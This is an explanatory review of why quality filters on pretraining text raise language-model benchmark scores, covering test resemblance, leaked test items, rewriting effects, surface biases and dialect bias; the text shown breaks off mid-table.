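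All these explanations are hard to separate because the medical tests are small. Filtering general web text raised ARC scores by about eleven points, which is large enough to detect on almost any test. The medical gain, if it exists, seems to be nearer one point. At MedMCQA's level of difficulty, a test would need nearly 20,000 questions for a one-point gain to reach two standard errors if the two models' answers were independent, or about 8,000 if exactly one model was right on a fifth of the questions. MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA have fewer than 6,000 questions combined.

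## Why do models trained on filtered text do better on tests?

Filtered text could raise test scores in three ways, which can all be partly true. It may contain more facts per page. It may contain less junk, so that less training is spent on menus and spam. Or it may resemble the tests in subject and form, so that training on it works as exam practice. This last explanation has the strongest evidence. The difference matters to someone who wants a model with medical knowledge, because training on more facts should improve its answers wherever those facts come up, while exam practice may improve only its exam results.

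### Text rich in facts

The simplest way to test the first explanation is to select text by its facts alone. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection*, came close to doing this. They collected five million terms for concepts, theories and facts, mostly from Wikipedia and academic papers, and scored each document x by the terms in it:

score(x) = d(x) · ln(c(x) + 1)

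Here d is the number of terms in the document divided by its length in tokens, and c is the share of the five million terms that appear in the document. That share is always tiny, so the logarithm is almost equal to c, and the score is roughly proportional to the density of terms multiplied by the number of different terms.

One experiment used models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese, with three runs for each selection method. On English knowledge tests, models trained on the highest-rated text scored 26.3%, those trained on random text 23.8%, and those trained on the lowest-rated text 20.3%. These gaps far exceed the variation between runs. But guessing gives about 25% on such tests, so none of the models showed much knowledge, and scores well below 25% suggest that the models also differed in how they picked an answer. On the Chinese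 knowledge tests, even models trained on the lowest-rated text did better than those trained on random text, scoring 26.6% compared with 25.2%.

Duan and colleagues also report an average gain of 2.4 points from further training of Llama-3-8B, which already scored well above guessing. That is more encouraging, but terms from academic papers are most common in text on academic subjects, which the tests also cover. Even a clear gain wouldn't show whether the model improved because of the facts in the text or because of its subjects.

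### Less junk

Junk may do less harm than one would expect. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that loss rises by only about 1% when random noise makes up 20% of the training text. It also reports that a model with lower loss can be 1.5% less accurate on later tasks, so a small change in loss doesn't rule out a larger effect on tests. And unlike with random noise, a model can learn to predict web junk such as menus and advertisements, which uses up some of its capacity.

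In the FineWeb-Edu experiment, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did as well on MMLU after 38 billion tokens as the model trained on FineWeb did after 350 billion. The filter keeps about 8.7% of FineWeb, so about 30 billion of those 350 billion tokens would have passed it. The two models had therefore been trained on similar amounts of high-scoring text when their scores matched, which would be expected if the other 320 billion tokens added almost nothing to the FineWeb model's MMLU score. This is a rough check, and the closeness of the 30 and 38 billion figures may be partly luck, because MMLU scores rise slowly in models of this size.

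Those 320 billion tokens were not junk in any general sense, though, because they made the FineWeb model better at predicting everyday text.

Even so, a filter can raise scores without selecting for teaching material. In *GAPERON*, a paper on French and English models built at Inria, a French research institute, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate pages for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens from each of four corpora. FineWeb-Edu and the top 10% of pages by this general rating gave the best average scores on five tests, including ARC and HellaSwag, and both beat unfiltered text. This agrees with Google's finding that a general prompt gives much of the educational prompt's gain on ARC.

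The approach did less well at full scale. The finished models, with up to 24 billion parameters, lagged behind their rivals on benchmarks, especially HellaSwag and MMLU, although a language model rated their continuations of ordinary text higher. Godey and colleagues expected some shortfall because the filter doesn't favour exam-like text, but they also list technical choices that could have contributed.

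### What a reference-set classifier ranks by

The most detailed study of why filtering works concerns reference-set classifiers, not educational-quality scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper from Apple and Oxford, examines the common belief that these classifiers work by finding web text that resembles the trusted collection.

Suppose that a classifier trains on equal numbers of trusted documents and ordinary web pages. Let p_T(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the trusted set, and p_W(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x came from the trusted set is:

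s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_W(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio p_T(x) / p_W(x), gives:

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

This score rises whenever r rises, so an ideal classifier ranks documents by the ratio of the two probabilities. A document can reach the top because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare on the web. Some invented numbers show the effect:

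| Kind of page | Per million trusted documents | Per million web pages | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News explainer | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Solved exercise | 500 | 20 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Product page | 10 | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The trusted set has six times as many news explainers as solved exercises, but solved exercises rank first because the web has so few of them.

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web text using five different trusted sets, including ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as they kept less of the web text. The exception was when the trusted set consisted of mathematical pages. There, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the text became too specialised.

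If the filters worked by finding text like the trusted set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. With ARC-Easy as the trusted set, they did. With the other four, as the filter became stricter, loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose. For two of these, OpenOrca (instructions with answers) and KnowledgePile (web pages dense in knowledge), strict filtering could leave the model worse at predicting the trusted set than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

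The ratio explains this, because the classifier in effect filters the trusted set as well as the web, favouring the trusted documents that look least like ordinary web pages. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile, a trusted set, into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest. The embeddings of the high-scoring documents were also closer to those of ARC-Easy's questions. Importance sampling, a rival method, picks web text in the proportions found in the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, it gave lower loss on that set than the classifier did, but lower accuracy on ARC-Easy.

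The paper also reports that a model trained on filtered text can score higher than one trained on the trusted text. The original trusted sets were too small to train on, so Nait Saada and colleagues built a larger one by using OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus. They then trained a second classifier with this 20% as its trusted set and used it to select the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%.

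This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both models trained on filtered web text and the second filter was twenty times as strict. Stricter filtering had already raised accuracy in the first experiment. The derivation above also predicts no benefit from the second round. Every document in the top 20% is exactly five times as common there as in the whole corpus, so an ideal second classifier would give them all the same score, and its top 1% would be a random sample of them. The gain must come from differences between the real classifier and an ideal one. The real classifier probably gives its highest scores to documents well above the 20% cutoff, much as the first classifier would select them with a stricter cutoff.

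### A test of quality that doesn't use benchmarks

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a ranking measures quality at all, which they call data-conditioning. A set A is better conditioned than a set B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B:

loss on B after training on A ≤ loss on B after training on B

With perfect training on unlimited text, a model trained on A could never predict B better than a model trained on B, which would already have found the best way to predict B. Real training is imperfect, and clean text may teach the patterns of a language faster, just as someone might learn to read smudged photocopies sooner by starting with clean print.

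To see whether the test works, researchers shuffled the tokens in some documents and made mixtures with different amounts of shuffled text. A model trained on a cleaner mixture usually predicted a dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one did. The main exception was training on text with no shuffled documents, because a model that has never seen shuffled documents predicts them badly.

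Nait Saada and colleagues divided web text into bands by the classifier's score, with OpenOrca as the trusted set. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on that 30% did, which suggests that the bottom band is poor. But they also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%, perhaps because the middle bands are more varied. The score can therefore separate bad text from average text, but by this test it does not rank the best text highest.

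The result for the bottom band fits the paper's title, but removing junk can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on ARC-Easy kept rising as the filter discarded average text too. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these classifiers should be seen only as a way to align training text with the tests.

A filter can fail the data-conditioning test and still select useful text. For example, a filter that picked chemistry lessons out of a general corpus might select text full of facts, but it would fail the test because a model trained on chemistry predicts hotel reviews badly.

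### What carries over to educational-quality scores

The density-ratio argument doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu, because its scorer estimates the rating that Llama would give a page, and that rating doesn't depend on how common such pages are. If solved exercises became much more common on the web, the scorer would rate each one as before, but a reference-set classifier retrained on the new web would rate them lower. The scorer also has no trusted set to filter by accident.

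The data-conditioning result probably applies to FineWeb-Edu too, because the model trained on it was also worse than the FineWeb model at predicting ordinary web text. With both kinds of filter, scores on school science rose while predictions of much other text got worse. That is hard to explain if the filters mainly remove junk, because wasting less training on junk should improve a model more widely.

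### Choosing text that resembles the tests

If resemblance explains the gains, selecting for resemblance directly should work even better. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, tried this at Apple with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It has three steps:

1. Turn the practice questions published with each benchmark, and a sample of ten million web documents, into embeddings.
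2. Have each question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, run it over the whole corpus, and keep the top tenth of the tokens.

One set of targets consisted of ten common benchmarks, and a second set consisted of 39 other tests. The table shows results, in per cent, for seven-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from one web corpus. TriviaQA, one of the ten benchmarks, is a set of quiz questions for which the model must supply the answer itself.

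| Text selection | Mean of the ten | Mean of the 39 | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 54.6 | 43.8 |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 63.1 | 43.4 |
| Resembles the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 62.6 | 47.9 |
| Resembles the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 63.1 | 46.1 |

Text chosen to resemble the ten benchmarks gave the best average score on them. The researchers estimated that reaching the same accuracy would take 4.7 times as much computing with unfiltered text and 1.8 times as much with text chosen by the DCLM classifier. But on the 39 tests that the selection had not targeted, the model did no better than one trained on unfiltered text. On a second corpus, Nemotron-CC, the same kind of selection raised the average on those 39 tests from 45.0% to 48.5%, though the broader DCLM classifier reached 50.4%.

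The trade-off is sharper when the filter targets a single test. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models of the same size on 140 billion tokens chosen to resemble MMLU alone. The MMLU score rose from 27.4% without filtering to 53.0%, while the TriviaQA score fell from 33.7% to 25.3%. The standard deviation between runs is about one point on each test, too little to explain either change. Whether filtering appears to have increased the model's knowledge therefore depends on the test used.

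Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that facts alone drive the gains. They selected web text to resemble various sources and averaged the results over the ten benchmarks. Text resembling Wikipedia gave 55.9%, almost the same as no filter (56.0%). Text resembling DM Mathematics, a collection of machine-generated school mathematics problems with answers, gave 60.4%. Unlike Wikipedia, DM Mathematics contains almost no facts, but it looks much more like an exam. The averages include several tests of language, so they could hide a gain in knowledge from the Wikipedia-like text. Still, if filters worked only by finding facts, selecting text that resembles Wikipedia should not have done so much worse than selecting text that resembles mathematics problems.

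Even word frequencies predict which corpus will do well on which test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compares the words in a test with the words in a corpus using cross-entropy:

H = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. The sum runs over all the words in the test, and a lower H means the corpus uses the test's words more often. For models with 3.4 billion parameters, H correctly predicted how FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and C4 would rank as training data on all eight tests compared. FineWeb-Edu had the lowest H on ARC and other science tests, and models trained on it scored highest on them. The same was true of C4, which is older and less selective, on HellaSwag.

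The same study then selected text from FineWeb-Edu, where every document had already passed the educational filter. Keeping the 20% of documents whose words best fitted seven tests raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's mean score on those tests from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other tests, the mean score rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, a change no larger than the variation between runs.

Text that uses words like "mitochondria" as often as a biology exam does is usually about biology, and a model may well learn biology from it. This makes it hard to separate completely the effect of resembling the test from the effect of added knowledge. These results show that a filter's gains depend on how well the text matches the test, but they don't rule out that the model also learned the subject.

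### Leaked test questions

Test questions sometimes appear on the web with their answers, and a filter that favours exam-like text will favour these pages too. To measure how strongly, Godey and colleagues added 35 test items to 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. Each item was a separate document containing the question, its solution and any answer options. Fifteen items came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K, and ten from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

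The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only the top 5% would therefore keep all of these items and discard 95% of everything else:

growth in leaked share = share of leaked items kept / share of all documents kept = 1 / 0.05 = 20

In a training run of fixed length, a leaked item would appear about 20 times as often with the filter as without it. Under DCLM's usual rule of keeping the top 10%, it would appear 10 times as often.

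FineWeb-Edu's scorer also ranked the test items consistently high, though not as high as the DCLM classifier did. It keeps roughly 9% of FineWeb, so filtering can increase the test items' share of the text by a factor of at most about 11, or less if some items fall below the threshold. Godey and colleagues suggest that exam questions and worked solutions naturally score well on a rubric about usefulness in teaching. Their own classifier, trained on general ratings of quality, gave the items no clear advantage.

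The experiment is small, with three questions from each of five MMLU subjects, and real leaks often sit in longer pages with other material. But leaks do occur on the web. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open models. They found the exact wording of 1% of MMLU's questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which included text filtered by the DCLM classifier. Some of these matches are false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

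Leaks probably account for only a small part of the gains from filtering. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. If memorised answers caused that whole gap, they would add about 1.5 points to its MMLU score (0.24 × 6.2). The true figure may be lower, because the matched questions may be easier. Other companies' models also did better on them, by 3.9 points for Llama 2 and 5.4 for Mistral. Exact copies didn't explain BETR's gains either, since the average over the ten benchmarks fell by only 0.2 points when Mizrahi and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with the tests.

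The evidence is less reassuring for FineWeb-Edu. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports that 1.39% of MMLU's items share a run of 13 words with a sample of FineWeb-Edu, compared with 0.64% for DCLM and 0.37% for C4. A match doesn't necessarily include the answer. But each sample held at most a million documents, a tiny part of its corpus, so the shares for the full corpora must be higher.

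The problem also seems to be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes showing four publicly available pretrained models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks. Some models then wrote out other items from the same benchmark, with options and answers. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong. This gives a conservative score, since a model might have answered some of those items correctly without the leak.

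### What a higher MMLU score shows

A filter that raises a model's MMLU score will probably also raise its scores on other multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, but the gain is weaker evidence that the model knows more. In the BETR experiments, the DCLM classifier raised MMLU by 8.5 points, while scores fell on two tests without answer options, by 0.4 on TriviaQA and 1.2 on WebQuestions. A group of world-knowledge tests among the 39 tests rose from 34.7% to 36.6%, so the classifier probably added some knowledge, but much less than the MMLU gain alone would suggest.

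Filtered text may raise scores partly because text full of questions and answers teaches small models to name the letter of the right option. Mizrahi and colleagues found that MMLU scores rose irregularly when models had to choose a letter, but smoothly when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' wording. A jump from 27.4% to 53.0% could therefore occur when a model that already knew the facts learns to choose the right letter.

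Training on the questions from some tests can also raise a model's scores on others. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the test questions of many benchmarks, but not on those of CareQA, which uses Spanish health exams. The model's CareQA score still rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%. The other questions may have taught it some medicine, but the result shows that a model can gain 17 points on a medical exam without a better collection of medical texts.

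The same doubts apply to FineWeb-Edu's four-point gain on MMLU. Its larger gain on ARC makes some real learning likely, but ARC is also multiple choice. Stronger evidence would be a gain on both multiple-choice questions and questions without answer options, from a filter that wasn't built around the test. The closest result is from BETR's selection for the 39 other tests, which raised MMLU by 8.5 points and TriviaQA by 2.3. Neither was among its targets, although the 39 did include another quiz, based on the television show *Jeopardy!*.

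## What can raise a text's score without adding knowledge?

Rewriting a web page in the style of Wikipedia tends to raise its educational-quality score, even when the rewriter is told not to add facts. In the main experiment on this, rewriting moved enough pages over the threshold to nearly double what a filter would keep. Reference-set classifiers also respond to surface features, such as a document's length.

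### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B, an openly available language model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in Wikipedia style. They told it to keep every fact, name, date and place, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's scorer and two NVIDIA scorers trained on ratings from other annotator models.

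| Scorer | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6 to 7% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Just over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The range for FineWeb-Edu reflects a discrepancy in the paper, which gives 6% in the main text and about 7% in the abstract.

A rise of 0.3 or 0.4 points can substantially increase the number of pages kept, because few pass the filter to begin with. The model card for FineWeb-Edu's scorer implies that about 7.5% of random pages score 3 or more, so letting in another 6 or 7% of pages would nearly double the number kept, unless rewriting also pushed many pages below the threshold. At a threshold of 4, the scorer keeps about 1% of original pages, and rewriting lets in roughly another 1%. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers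 tested.

In one published example, rewriting a customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which is enough to pass because the filter rounds it to 3. The original begins, "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had." The rewrite has a heading and begins, "A user recently prepared a cup of tea". Both versions cover the same few details, such as the amount of water and the steeping times, and neither would teach a pupil much.

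Another page, which promotes a classroom worksheet on binary code, already scored high before the rewrite, at 4.17, and scored 4.15 afterwards. It mentions students, homework and a lesson but never explains how binary code works. The scorer may give high scores to text that mentions teaching even when it doesn't explain the subject, though one page isn't enough to tell how common this is.

Rewritten text also gets higher scores from models that rate general quality rather than educational value. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a 2026 paper, used one such model, DataMan. Original web text averaged 3.28 and ordinary rephrasings averaged 4.10. Rephrasings from a model trained with a reward for quality averaged 4.26.

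Site owners who want their text in training data could exploit such a preference by reformatting their pages.

### Do the rewritten pages deserve their higher scores?

Part of the rise in score may be correct under the rubric, which gives points for coherence and a clear, consistent style. Putting a muddled explanation in order makes it more useful for teaching, even if the facts stay the same.

Qwen may also have changed more than the style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and noise, and their own examples show some. The rewritten tea review has about a quarter more words than the original, despite the 10% limit on tokens, and the rewritten worksheet page ends with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. Other rewrites may have removed advertisements or added explanations, so the average rise in score may not be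 due to style alone.

If the rewrites kept the facts unchanged, the filter may be rejecting useful pages because of how they look, as well as accepting empty pages that look like encyclopaedia articles. Either mistake would raise the number of pages that cross the threshold after rewriting.

The experiment included no training runs, so it doesn't show whether the pages that crossed the threshold would help or harm a model. The closest evidence comes from Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They sorted FineWeb pages by FineWeb-Edu score, had a small Gemma model rewrite some of them, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens of each mixture. The averages below cover twelve tests and aren't plain percentages of correct answers, so only the differences between them matter here.

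| Training text | Average | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Originals scoring 0 or 1 | 8.83 | 3.87 |
| Half those originals, half tutorial-style rewrites of such pages | 9.63 | 5.73 |
| Originals scoring 4 or 5 | 11.82 | 17.31 |
| Half those originals, half Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages | 13.14 | 19.46 |
| Half those originals, half tutorial-style rewrites of pages scoring 0 or 1 | 12.99 | 18.34 |
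| Half those originals, half tutorial-style rewrites of pages scoring 4 or 5 | 14.30 | 21.34 |

Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the average test score by 1.3 points, even for pages that had already scored high, so a scorer that rates this style highly may be detecting something useful to a model. But about two-thirds of that gain came from two reading-comprehension tests, in which the model answers questions about a supplied passage. The gains on ARC and MMLU were smaller, about two points and one point, and could come from the model seeing the same facts in a second wording.

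Replacing half of a low-scoring training text with tutorials made from low-scoring pages closed only about a quarter of the gap to high-scoring originals. Combining the same kind of tutorials with an equal amount of high-scoring text worked better than using high-scoring originals alone. Tutorials made from high-scoring pages did even better, so the source page still mattered after the change of format. None of these runs tested Wikipedia-style rewrites of low-scoring pages, which made up most of the scoring experiment.

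A German experiment in *From Data to Device* found a larger benefit. Qwen3-8B rewrote pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 as expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on these rewrites did about as well as models trained on original pages that scored above 2 or above 3. However, the rewrites were about 13% shorter, probably because Qwen3-8B dropped repetition and other clutter, and asking for a textbook encourages the model to add its own explanations. The result therefore shows that rewriting can improve a page, but not that a change of style alone does so.

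Two studies that used other measures of quality found smaller or mixed benefits. *BeyondWeb* (2025) combined high-quality web text with rewrites. It reported 48.6% accuracy when the rewrites came from low-quality pages and 49.2% when they came from high-quality ones. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared rewrites with originals after keeping only the top-ranked tenth of each. Models trained on the rewrites alone did worse at all three scales tested, though mixing the two raised MMLU scores. A high rank may therefore be weaker evidence of training value for a rewrite than for an original.

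A direct test would use the pages that crossed the threshold after rewriting in the 100,000-page experiment. Researchers could train one model on the original pages, one on the rewrites, and one on the same amount of text that passed without rewriting. If the rewrites trained a model no better than the originals did, their higher scores would not reflect better training text. If the rewrites worked as well as the text that passed without rewriting, their higher scores would be justified.

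### Length and symbols

Reference-set classifiers also respond to surface cues, because they can use any difference between the trusted collection and ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca's instructions and answers gave shorter documents higher scores. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so length helped the classifier distinguish them.

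Sampling different lengths from OpenOrca didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when the web examples were also shortened to match. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile, whose documents come from the web, didn't show this bias.

Educational scores tend to favour longer documents, as in the French and Romanian corpora. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a ten-word page can't explain much. To measure a length bias, researchers would have to vary length while keeping the quality of the explanation fixed.

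A classifier can even score nonsense above good prose. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples as the DCLM filter. They found many meaningless scripts among the texts it gave a 100% probability of being high quality, and many well-formed texts that resembled news articles among those it gave 0%, including one about fashion companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic.

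They suggest that the classifier learned to treat a news style as a sign of low quality because news is common on the web but rare in the trusted collections, which mostly contain questions and answers. They also suggest that, because one of the trusted collections contains a lot of code and mathematics, strings of symbols may look like high-quality text to a classifier that can't distinguish meaningful strings from meaningless ones. The first explanation fits the density-ratio argument, under which an ideal classifier also gives text a lower score for being common on the web.

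This evidence has limits. Seo and colleagues trained their own version of the classifier and were promoting a rival filter. They describe examples from the two extremes but don't say how often such errors occur. They also didn't test an educational scorer, which may make different mistakes.

### The unread part of a long document

Both NVIDIA scorers have the same 512-token limit as FineWeb-Edu's scorer. FineWeb-Edu's dataset page, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, lists documents of up to 159,000 tokens. If the scorer processes only the opening of a document that long, the score is based on about 0.3% of the text, but the filter keeps or discards the whole document.

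Suppose a 3,000-token page opens with a clear 500-token account of how the kidneys work, then lists vitamin pills for sale. The scorer reads little beyond the account, so the page may pass even though five-sixths of it is a catalogue. Conversely, a useful lecture transcript may be rejected because it begins with exam dates and a change of room. A larger window reduces both errors, and the French medical scorer described earlier could read 8,192 tokens.

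The scorer's 512-token window might also explain part of the effect of rewriting. If Qwen cut greetings or menus from the top of a long page, more of the page's substance would fit into it. That can't explain the tea review, because both versions are short enough for the scorer to read in full.

### Annotator error and copying error

When rewriting a text raises its score without adding knowledge, the fault can lie with the annotator model or with the scorer trained on its ratings. The annotator model may overrate encyclopaedic prose, and the scorer has accurately learned to do the same. Or the annotator model may rate both versions alike, while the scorer has learned to rely on style because encyclopaedic style often went with high ratings in its training sample.

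To separate these causes, researchers could give both versions of each page to the annotator model and to trained human raters who don't know which version is which. Let ΔS be the change in the scorer's score from the original to the rewrite, ΔA the change in the annotator model's rating, and ΔH the change in the average human rating. Then:

ΔS = ΔH + (ΔA − ΔH) + (ΔS − ΔA)

The first term is the improvement that people see under the rubric, the second is the annotator model's error, and the third is the copying error. For the tea review, ΔS is 2.24. If people raised their rating by 0.2 and Llama raised its rating by 1.2 (both invented figures), then 0.2 points would be deserved, 1.0 would be annotator error and 1.04 would be copying error. To estimate these terms, researchers would need to average over many randomly chosen pages, because single ratings are noisy and the most dramatic examples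 are likely to contain unusually large errors.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace much of the problem to the annotator model, Llama, because its scores and those of their human raters differ by an average of 0.77 points. That average doesn't show whether Llama favours Wikipedia's style. To test this, they would need to check whether rewriting a page widens the gap, but they report no annotator ratings of the rewrites.

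Comparing the three scorers doesn't settle the matter either, because they learned from different annotator models but share an embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m. Llama, Mixtral and Nemotron may all rate encyclopaedic prose more highly, or the embedding may make style easier to detect than teaching value. Researchers could test the second possibility by training scorers on the same Llama ratings with several embedding models. If the effect of rewriting on scores varied greatly between these scorers, much of it would come from errors in reproducing Llama's ratings. If rewriting raised scores by the same amount in every scorer that reproduced the ratings accurately, the fault would more likely lie in the ratings, and making the scorer more accurate wouldn't remove it.

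## Whose writing do the filters remove?

Quality filters tend to give low scores to informal writing and to text in some dialects, and they can treat languages unequally. Much of the evidence comes from filters that don't use educational scores. FineWeb-Edu's filter appears to remove nearly all web text in African American Language, but the available figures don't show how much of this is due to the dialect and how much to informality.

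### School newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, a reference-set classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web text. They ran it on 910,000 student newspaper articles from 1,410 US high schools, so that all the texts were of the same kind. They then matched each school to census data for its area.

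Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from schools in wealthier, more urban areas with more graduates. Each factor had a small effect when the others were held constant. Moving from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raised a newspaper's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.069. Each doubling of local home values added 0.010, and going from no graduates to all graduates would add 0.059. Suppose that one school is in a rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 20% of adults have degrees, and another is in a city where homes cost $400,000 and 60% have degrees. The expected gap is:

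0.069 + 2 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 0.059 ≈ 0.11

The number of articles that a gap of 0.11 would remove depends on the threshold. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

The gap may come mostly from the subject and length of the articles, rather than from how students in different places use English. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than articles about food, and doubling an article's length added 0.09. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject or length. If newspapers in wealthy cities run longer articles and more politics, that alone could produce the gap. The filter would still remove more writing from poor rural areas, but a developer would need to know the cause to correct the gap.

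The scores also didn't track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. The scores were only weakly related to writing skill. Across 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored 0.67 higher than essays on the comparison question. FineWeb-Edu's scorer works differently, so these results may not apply to it.

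### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many African Americans use, with its own grammatical rules. One is the habitual "be", as in "He be driving", which means he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on tweets to look for AAL in 12 pretraining corpora. It labelled about 0.03% of the pages in a sample of FineWeb as AAL, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu.

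The share of AAL in FineWeb-Edu is therefore about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb. Since FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps roughly 8% of all pages, it must keep only about 0.26% of the pages labelled as AAL, or about one in 400.

However, many of those labels are wrong. Deas and colleagues had three AAL speakers check a sample from C4, an older web corpus. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which any good filter should remove.

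Mislabelled spam can't explain the whole drop, though. About 42% of the labelled texts have features of AAL, when weighted by how common each level of probability is in C4. If the same is true of FineWeb, and every labelled page in FineWeb-Edu has these features, the filter would keep 0.26% / 0.42, or about 0.6%, of the pages with real features of AAL, which is still less than a tenth of the rate for all pages.

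It remains unclear whether the filter penalises AAL itself or the kinds of page where people write it. At least 12% of the labelled pages in C4 overlap with hip-hop lyrics, and an educational filter would presumably reject most song lyrics in any dialect. The Paloma results also suggest that informality matters a great deal, because filtering made the model much worse at predicting the "white" tweets too.

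Deas and colleagues also compared filters directly. They took web pages that their classifier labelled as AAL with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number that it labelled just as confidently as White Mainstream English, their term for the variety common in news and on Wikipedia. They ran 16 filters over both sets and put the results on a common scale:

z = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

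Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages lower average scores. These averages don't measure removal rates, which would depend on each filter's threshold.

Ten of the 16 filters were older or simpler, including reference-set classifiers, a toxicity detector and a detector of English. The other six relied on large language models. Two of these measure educational value: FineWeb-Edu's scorer and one of the four criteria in QuRating. The rest were QuRating's scores for style, facts and required expertise, and AskLLM, which prompts a model to assess whether a text would be good training data. Two of the three exceptions to the general pattern were reference-set classifiers that used Wikipedia as their good examples, so at least five of the six model-based scores must have been lower for AAL, including at least one of the two educational ones.

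The two sets of pages differed in more than dialect. The pages in White Mainstream English were about one and a half times as long, and educational scores tend to rise with length. Texts labelled AAL with high probability are also more often mislabelled. In C4, only about 30% of those with a probability of at least 0.8 had features of AAL, so much of this test may have compared keyword lists with ordinary prose.

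A second test used sources known to contain AAL: transcribed conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations, which are natural speech, higher than the lyrics and tweets, which are more common online. The test can't measure a penalty for dialect alone because it had no matching conversations in White Mainstream English.

### Mentions of gender and region

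Filters can also remove a page for mentioning a group of people, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned genders or world regions. All four screen for harmful content and don't measure educational value or general quality, but developers may use such filters alongside an educational one.

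Hatebase is a list of slurs, and the Shutterstock list contains mostly sexual words. The Dolma filter is a fastText toxicity classifier, and HateBERT is a language model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each one flagged:

| Sentences that mention | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
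| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
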